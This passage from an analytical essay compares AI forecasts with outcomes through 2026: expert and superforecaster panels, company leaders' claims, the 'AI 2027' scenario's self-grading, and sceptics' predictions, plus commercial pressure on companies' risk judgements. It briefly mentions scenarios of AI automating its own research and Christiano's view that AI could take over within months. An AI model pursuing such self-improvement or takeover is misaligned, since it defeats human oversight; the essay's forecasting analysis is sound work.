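Respondents did worse at forecasting events outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the ranges they gave with 80% confidence contained it.

The forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a single year, which was faster than even these enthusiasts had expected.

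By contrast, they overestimated public concern about technology. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who think about AI risk every day may have assumed that others would soon do the same.

They also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that it would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy. OpenAI raised both. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, but OpenAI raised that rating too.

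To get a high rating, a model had to either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wanted to create a known one. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to devise anything new, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that models would provide much uplift, meaning extra ability, to people without expertise, and they were wrong about that. Epoch AI adds that another study found superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated biological uplift. If so, the experts made the same error as everyone else despite their professional knowledge. Knowing how hard laboratory work is may even have made them more doubtful that a chatbot could help with it. However, OpenAI sets these ratings itself, so the outcome is the company's judgement of its own model, and nobody has observed a group of novices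 building a weapon.

### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, designed to track expert opinion month by month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff from AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

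The panel has underestimated AI too. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems on a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This is weak evidence of five years' progress in a few weeks, because the test contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the previous four leading models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number AI could solve.

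METR's time horizon, a better measure than the last example's, is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. With more than seven months left in the year, AI had already passed the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

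The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, which was METR's average rate since 2019. But the doubling time had been much shorter since 2024, so extending the recent trend would have given a more accurate forecast.

AI has probably also surpassed the panel's forecast for FrontierMath. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the benchmark's main set of problems by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of its separate, harder top tier. These forecasts all underestimated AI progress, and the misses all reflect the same burst of it, so they are no more independent than the tournament's four results.

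Superforecasters now predict faster progress than experts on some questions. They were more cautious than experts in 2022, and in late 2025 experts still tended to expect more progress where the two groups differed. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters' estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 had also risen about twice as much as experts' estimate, though from a lower starting point. If good forecasters can learn from published results, an expert's early advantage may not last long.

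The panel's date for AGI is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. An expert who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

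That result is odd given the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave 2047 as the date for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks, including physical ones. Three years later, after rapid progress, the panel gave a slightly later date for an easier target. The respondents and the questions both differed, and the questions may affect the results of a timeline survey more than anything the respondents know.

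### A question that went wrong

One of the panel's most quoted results is ambiguous. The survey described three scenarios for AI progress, called slow, moderate and rapid, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the world. The average expert answered 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress by 2030.

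Those two questions can have different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the percentage who will choose "rapid" is then 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 20 = 27%, nearly three times the probability she gives to rapid progress.

The institute corrected its wording after critics explained the problem. It defended the question because it wants to score its panellists in 2030, and even if people still disagree then about how fast progress has been, it can count their votes. That is a good reason to ask the question, but at least one superforecaster has said he misread it, and nobody can tell how many others did.

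The scenarios are also a weakness, because all three describe considerable progress. Even in the slow one, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expects less than that still has to choose one of the three. These objections apply to the scenario question, not to the panel's forecasts of test scores.

### Where are the builders?

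Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. But the industry group contains few builders of frontier models, so this finding doesn't show that building AI makes no difference to what people expect from it. Karger and colleagues report that only 20 of the 76 industry experts who completed the panel's first three surveys worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip supplier Nvidia. If staff with access to unreleased models held unusual views, the other 56 experts' answers could easily mask them.

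Karger and colleagues sought out AI company employees for their survey on how AI would affect the American economy, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in March 2026. They sent about 2,200 invitations, including some duplicates, to research and engineering staff at AI companies and offered $100 an hour. Thirty people finished the survey, which took about eight hours on average, and 27 of them met the study's criteria. The response rate of 1 or 2 percent is a serious problem because engineers who give up a working day to forecast labour statistics may not be typical of their colleagues.

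The study's main results also combine these 27 people with 25 policy researchers as "AI experts", so those results can't show what the company employees alone thought. The combined group can still be compared with 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

Here Karger and colleagues asked economists, superforecasters, AI experts and the public about the same three scenarios. They gave the chance that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match to reality, which avoids the confusion over percentages of panellists. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median chance given to it was 10% among economists and superforecasters, 15% among AI experts and 19% among the public.

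The AI experts disagreed with one another far more than their median differed from the economists'. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 5% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. For the slow scenario, the middle half of their answers ran from 16.5% to 60%, while the medians of the four groups ran only from 30% to about 40%. Knowing that someone is an AI expert is therefore little help in guessing their forecast. Karger and colleagues measured beliefs, though, and nobody can score these forecasts until 2030, so a small group of the experts could still turn out to be right.

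Opinion was also changing while they collected answers, between October 2025 and February 2026. When LEAP asked similar questions in February and early March, economists gave the rapid scenario a median chance of 20% and AI experts gave it 23%. The change may reflect faster progress in AI over the winter or a different set of respondents.

The groups differed more about what powerful AI would do to the economy. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. But half of the AI experts gave figures between 3.1% and 10%, so even here they disagreed more among themselves than with the economists.

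Karger and colleagues also tried to work out why people's growth forecasts differed. Two forecasters might disagree about how likely rapid AI is, or about how much growth it would bring. Suppose both expect 2% growth without rapid AI and 6% with it, but one gives rapid AI a 40% chance and the other 15%. Their overall forecasts are 3.6% and 2.6%, and they disagree only about AI. Now suppose both give rapid AI a 25% chance and still expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 8% growth with it and the other 4%. Their overall forecasts are 3.5% and 2.5%, and they disagree only about economics.

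Disagreement about growth to 2030 came much more from different views of the economic effects of rapid AI progress than from different views of how likely that progress was. Views of the economic effects accounted for 16.1% of the total variation in the economists' forecasts, and views of the likelihood accounted for 0.3%. For AI experts, the figures were 14.3% and 0.5%. Nearly all the rest was each person's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent disagreement about economics may come from people imagining different machines under the same label. But their result suggests that an AI expert and an economist could agree completely about what AI will be able to do and still give very different forecasts for jobs and growth, where experience of building models is least relevant.

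## How have the public predictions of company leaders, safety forecasters and sceptics turned out?

Each camp likes to quote its opponents' worst predictions, so the verdict depends on who picks the predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known forecasts. By September 2026 it had settled five, with one hit and four misses, and all four misses had predicted too much of AI too soon. A month later, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little.

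AI Forecast Ledger and Todd can both be right, because they looked at different kinds of predictions. AI Forecast Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", and predictions usually attract attention by being extreme. Todd relied largely on surveys and forecasting panels, where everybody answers the same question and moderate answers count as much as extreme ones.

### How to read a prediction

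Even a well-calibrated forecaster gets some predictions wrong, so critics and admirers can always find examples to support their view of her. A list of her predictions is fair only if they were chosen by a rule that ignores how they turned out. Lists of famous predictions are rarely fair in this sense, because people remember the ones that were spectacularly right or wrong.

A prediction's score also depends on its exact wording. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger lists this as "Radiologists obsolete", which is a claim about jobs. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about reading images and got the timing wrong. His prediction had failed by 2021 under either interpretation, but the two would be scored quite differently today.

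A prediction also needs a date that others can check. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that he and his colleagues had expected in 2019 that AI models would be earning billions of dollars within five years. The models did earn that much, but a listener would need a record from 2019 to give him credit for predicting it. Even a dated prediction deserves little credit if it only extends a trend that everyone can see.

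Finally, hit-or-miss scoring ignores the size of an error. The AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one with AI, though mathematicians have yet to validate the result. Todd points to a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving one was about 2054. If the solution holds up, McLaughlin was wrong by less than a year and the researchers by almost 28 years, but if predictions are scored only when their deadlines pass, only McLaughlin's has been marked wrong so far.

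### Company leaders

Amodei's prediction about programming is probably the most quoted. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all" of it. The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), is dated 11 March 2025, so his deadlines were about September 2025 and March 2026.

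Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Nobody has shown that AI was writing anything like 90% of the world's code by September 2025. That October, he said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. But Anthropic later reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared software) in May 2026. That figure, which is Anthropic's own, suggests that the company had still not reached 90% eight months after the first deadline. Amodei may have been counting differently, since programmers write a lot of code that they never merge.

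Amodei was too early, but he was much closer than a forecast of no change would have been. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Fourteen months after Amodei spoke, his "essentially all" was too high by less than 20 percentage points, at least at Anthropic, while predicting no change would have been too low by more than 75.

Amodei went on to say that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure, and that AI would make them more productive until it could do those things too. People who quote the prediction often leave this out. He was predicting who would write the code, and did not claim that programmers would be out of work within a year.

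In the same conversation he made a bigger prediction that will be easier to score. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that a person can do remotely. The four years end in March 2029. His Brier score on this prediction will be between 0.04 and 0.09 if it comes true and between 0.49 and 0.64 if it doesn't.

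Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had improved about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of a year or two hardly matters in a ten-year forecast, but it makes a six-month forecast badly wrong.

Sam Altman worded his prediction more cautiously. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Because he said only that this might happen, he can't really be wrong. AI Forecast Ledger still counts the prediction as a miss, but it looks closer to half right. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September 2025, so companies were clearly using agents. There is much less evidence that agents materially changed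 those companies' output that year.

In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." *2025 in AI predictions* rates this as mostly false, but adds that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. A model can answer a wider range of law and chemistry questions than any one person and still fail at something a child finds easy. Gary Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that the prediction was wrong, but Musk didn't take the bet.

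Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in January 2025 that Meta and its rivals would probably have an AI that could do a mid-level engineer's work that year. In July 2026 he admitted that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. His admission is more believable than most claims by company leaders, because Meta has spent heavily on AI and gains nothing from admitting slow progress.

Todd suggests correcting for this habit by expecting something in six to 18 months when a company leader says it will happen in six. This rule fits Amodei's claim reasonably well, but Todd worked it out after seeing the results. Those results also come from a period of unusually fast progress, and in a slower one the same leaders might have been wrong by much more.

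### Cotra and Kokotajlo

Safety forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a model of when developers would be able to afford enough computing power to train human-level AI, with a median of around 2050. Scott Alexander found in a retrospective, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that she was close on how much companies would spend and how far the price of computing would fall. Her large error was assuming that algorithms, which determine how much a developer gets out of each chip, would improve by 30% a year. They improved by about 200% a year.

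Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while growth of 200% a year multiplies it by 243. At the higher rate, developers would get about 65 times as much out of the same chips as Cotra expected. She had said efficiency growth was the part of the model she was least sure of.

Daniel Kokotajlo did better with a less formal method. In August 2021, before he joined OpenAI and more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He expected chatbots to spread widely, models to improve by reasoning in steps, companies to spend $100 million on a single training run, and the United States to restrict chip exports to China. Alexander, who later worked with him, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right", then qualified this. Kokotajlo had expected the export restrictions in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He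 had expected AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that had not arrived by 2025.

The essay is impressive, although Kokotajlo expected two technical and political events to come later than they did, and one effect on society to be worse than it was. But the essay is famous because it turned out well, and nobody keeps a list of the scenarios from 2021 that failed. Some of its predictions may also have been common among the few people who followed language models closely at the time, in which case they share the credit.

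The predictions of Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, have been less accurate so far. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A two-year scorecard of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum leaves that claim open, but finds AI revenue well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched.

### Grading "AI 2027"

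Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which a fictional company automates its own research and builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, one of his co-authors, described themselves as "highly uncertain" when they released it, but many readers took it as a firm prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing, but his median had moved to 2028 by the time they published.

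A detailed scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If it contains 20 independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is only 12%. So the AI Futures Project graded the scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it predicted. A score of 1 means that events moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. That took about six months instead of two, so the pace was roughly a third of what was predicted.

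Overall, measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors gave these marks to their own work, and several depend on judgement. Their 65% is an average across categories. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the authors thought would count for too much. On METR's time horizon, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the authors' model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

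AI Futures Project was probably too hard on itself on one item. The scenario's estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research started too high, because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down. AI Futures Project told a reader that the trial led it to lower that starting estimate, so its estimate for late 2025 ended up about where it had originally put early 2025. But it also judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, and some of those were easy. It admitted that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when it was written.

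They published their calculations and chose a less flattering average than they could have, which makes their grading more trustworthy than most self-assessments. If 65% is right, the scenario was too fast by a factor of about 1.5, and anyone who expected less than about 42% of its pace was too slow by a larger factor. In July 2026 they put the figure at about 75%, and Todd, citing their August estimates, gives a range of 70% to 90%. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company.

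Ramez Naam, who is outside the *AI 2027* project, assesses its scenario more harshly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared the scenario with OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI on real research tasks. In those records, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario had projected. This seriously challenges the scenario's claims about usefulness, because real work is messier than a benchmark. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because it hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

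The authors have also changed their own forecasts repeatedly. Their timelines got longer during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made little further change, and the three said they felt somewhat more confident.

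That confidence lasted less than three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's November assessment of Anthropic as implying that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. If METR is right, this speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a three-year shift shows that the earlier date was unreliable.

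It is too early to judge their new forecasts, or a more alarming one by Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

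### Marcus and LeCun

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that making models larger was beginning to fail as a way to improve truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He thought further progress would require hybrid systems that also manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as ordinary software does. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and it reasoned much better than its predecessors.

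Some later results support Marcus's case for hybrids. The DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad used software that checks proofs by formal rules. But the systems that reached gold in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without such software. He was also too pessimistic about how AI would progress in mathematics. Todd notes that Marcus dismissed a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy", though it was one of the few to anticipate AI's recent results.

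He has done better with short deadlines. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring no massive advance, meaning no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He also expected price wars, seven to ten models at about GPT-4's level, and no robust solution to hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. GPT-5 didn't appear until August 2025, prices fell sharply, and models still hallucinate. But o1, which many people would call a massive advance, came out in 2024.

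Yann LeCun's claims are bolder. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it, and that no text explains this. He said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text was "never going to learn about this". By 2023 chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves. They could also handle variations that LeCun hadn't described, which counts against the objection that they had learned the answer from his own explanation on the internet.

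LeCun also made a mathematical argument that language models were doomed. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, the chance is 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and less than 1 in 20,000 for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

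The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models such as o1 often write thousands of tokens before answering and correct errors along the way. Up to a point, they are usually more accurate when they write more, whereas the formula implies that accuracy falls with length.

LeCun's main claim, that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, has not been refuted. But it has no deadline, so only a language model reaching that level could refute it, and even then people would argue about whether the system still counted as a language model. His observation that people learn physical skills such as driving from far less practice than machines need still holds.

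*My AI Predictions for 2027*, another sceptical forecast, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The vague wording limits the usefulness of the deadline, since readers could already disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack was "particularly scary".

### Public bets

People who bet on a prediction have to agree on terms. In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left a senior policy post at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise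 Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

On those terms, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. The bet is demanding because three of the tasks require a book, a screenplay and a scientific discovery worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel respectively, and AI must manage at least one of these even if it manages the other seven tasks. Recent results in mathematics make the proof-checking task, and perhaps the discovery, look more achievable than they did in 2024. The bet is still open, and a panel of judges will decide it. Marcus also made the fairly safe prediction that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and he appears to have been right.

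Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano, who both fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, recorded opposing forecasts in 2021 and 2022. Yudkowsky expected AI to progress in sudden jumps, while Christiano expected smoother progress. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8%. AI succeeded, which should at least double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour on this narrow question. The result is much weaker evidence for his prediction that superhuman AI will kill everyone.

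### The record so far

| Claim | Date | Deadline | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Too fast |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Agents in use, little sign of the larger change | Somewhat too fast |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Mostly false | Too fast |
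| Zuckerberg: AI equal to a mid-level engineer | January 2025 | End of 2025 | In July 2026 he said agents had been slower than expected | Too fast |
| Cotra: human-level AI around 2050 | 2020 | None | Open, but algorithms improved much faster than she assumed | Too slow on algorithms |
| Kokotajlo: *What 2026 Looks Like* | August 2021 | 2026 | Mostly right | Mixed |
| *AI 2027*: progress during 2025 | April 2025 | End of 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Too fast |
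| Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | March 2022 | None | Large advances since | Too slow |
| Marcus: no massive advance | March 2024 | End of 2024 | Right about GPT-5, doubtful because of o1 | Slightly too slow |
| LeCun: text alone can't teach a model that an object moves with its table | January 2022 | Never | Chatbots answered correctly by 2023 | Too slow |
| Brundage: AI does eight of ten tasks | December 2024 | End of 2027 | Open | Not yet known |

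The table gives good reason to expect the next short deadline from a company leader to be missed. It doesn't show how well calibrated the leaders are, because none of the four attached a probability to his claim. The sample of safety forecasts is tiny and mostly one man's work, and the most important year in *AI 2027* is still to come.

The sceptics' errors are harder to measure in years because their boldest claims had no deadline. They were also unlucky to write just before a burst of rapid progress. If progress had stalled in 2023, Marcus's essay might now be as celebrated as Kokotajlo's, even though the reasoning in both would be the same.

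## Do commercial pressures distort builders' judgements of risk?

The evidence up to December 2026 suggests that commercial pressure strongly affects what frontier companies do and what their staff feel free to say. There is much less evidence that it has changed how dangerous they think AI is. Most of the company leaders whose predictions missed had expected AI to advance faster than it did. That mistake can help them raise money, but it doesn't show that they overestimate or underestimate the danger. Their judgement of whether their own company can handle the danger is probably the most vulnerable to commercial pressure.

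### Which way does money push?

Before a launch, a company gains if people think its model is safe, but when it is selling shares, it gains if they think the model is extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, wrote in its filing that "each new version of a Claude model directly accelerates development of the next". Days after the listing, Dario Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes both statements. They are compatible, but Anthropic presented the process to investors as a selling point, while Amodei described it to everyone else as a hazard.

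Regulation can also help or hurt large AI companies, depending on the rule. Suppose new testing rules cost every developer $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $65 billion but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million, so the large company might welcome the rules. But a rule that lets officials halt a dangerous training run mostly threatens whoever has the most advanced models. The kind of regulation a company wants is therefore evidence about whether it is seeking regulation for profit.

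A frontier company profits most from believing that AI is immensely powerful, that it is dangerous in careless hands, and that the company itself is careful. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, describes something close to this in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). In September, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, insisting that Jacob Coxon's resignation had not been mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that interpretation almost immediately.

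Sceptics have money at stake too. A slowdown would hurt Nvidia. Yann LeCun's company, worth about $3 billion, is betting on a different approach to AI and would benefit if investors decided that language models are a dead end. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted much of the online campaign against people who warn about AI, though it grants that the groups spreading the warnings are also well funded. Meta put $65 million into its political campaign for the midterm elections and later withdrew $25 million, which suggests that even a committed opponent of regulation may adjust its spending when public opinion changes.

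### How interest gets into a judgement

Money can affect what people conclude even when they don't lie. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the same papers from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked both to guess what a judge had awarded. Accurate guesses earned a small bonus. The plaintiffs guessed about $18,500 more than the defendants, in a lawsuit for roughly $100,000. When students learned their roles only after reading the papers, the gap was about $6,900. Much of the bias therefore came from reading the evidence while already on a side, as anyone does who assesses a model their employer wants to launch.

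Recruitment can produce a similar result without changing anyone's mind. People who think AI is a fad don't apply to frontier companies, and most people who are certain it will kill everyone don't either. Resignations change the mix further. If 40 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried, and half of those 40 leave while everyone else stays, the worried share falls from 40% to 25%.

Safety advocates disagree about whether worried employees should stay at AI companies. Scott Alexander opposes telling these employees that they should quit regardless of their job or what rival companies do. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, Alexander argues, survival depends partly on having people inside the companies who take the danger seriously. Mowshowitz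 answers that resigning and raising the alarm plainly works, and that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. They may both be right about the effects. Outsiders learn something from a public resignation, but the calm of the remaining staff becomes slightly weaker evidence about the risk because a worried colleague has left.

Company shares are the incentive people mention most. They can distort judgement despite the common objection that nobody would risk their own life for shares, because one person's choice barely affects the risk. Suppose an engineer would forfeit $5 million by leaving, and her departure would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. Her choice affects her finances far more than the risk, so she has a strong motive to find staying reasonable and little practical reason to examine closely whether it is.

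Deadlines can distort judgements of risk by leaving less time for testing. A tester can report everything she finds honestly and still find less than she would have with another month. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

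### Drug trials and the space shuttle

Researchers have measured this kind of bias better in medicine than in any other field, because companies and independent researchers often test similar products. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane Collaboration review, combined 75 papers on the subject. Studies paid for by the manufacturer of a drug or device reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 60% of independent studies favoured a product, about 76% of sponsored ones would.

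The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks of quality, and they more often hid from patients and doctors who was getting the real treatment. But a sponsor can still compare its drug with a weak rival, choose a flattering measure of success or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely as the others to reach a favourable conclusion, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Money seems to have influenced both what researchers studied and how they described what they found.

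That is a good reason to be wary of a frontier company's tests of its own models, but we can't assume the effect is the same size in AI. There are no matched sets of company and independent studies of the same AI model, and "favourable" is harder to define because a company may profit from reporting that its model is frighteningly capable.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight near 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

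The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two of those flights ended with the shuttle destroyed. If the managers' estimate had been right, the probability of losing at least two in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. With a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been about 39%.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' number. They might have been exaggerating to keep government money coming, or they might have believed it because they had lost touch with their own engineers. An outsider couldn't tell which was true. NASA was a public agency under pressure from schedules and budgets, so removing the profit motive from AI wouldn't necessarily remove the distortion.

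The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching because cold weather might stiffen the rubber seals. NASA, Thiokol's customer, objected. During a break in the call, a senior Thiokol manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Under this pressure, Lund changed his recommendation without having seen any new data.

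The parallel with AI is imperfect. Feynman's engineers could draw on the record of about 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, and nobody has comparable figures for superhuman AI. The companies' leaders also differ from NASA's managers, since Amodei says publicly that there is a 25% chance of things going really badly. Jensen Huang's estimate of zero is much closer to the managers' 1 in 100,000.

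### What staff say, and what it costs them

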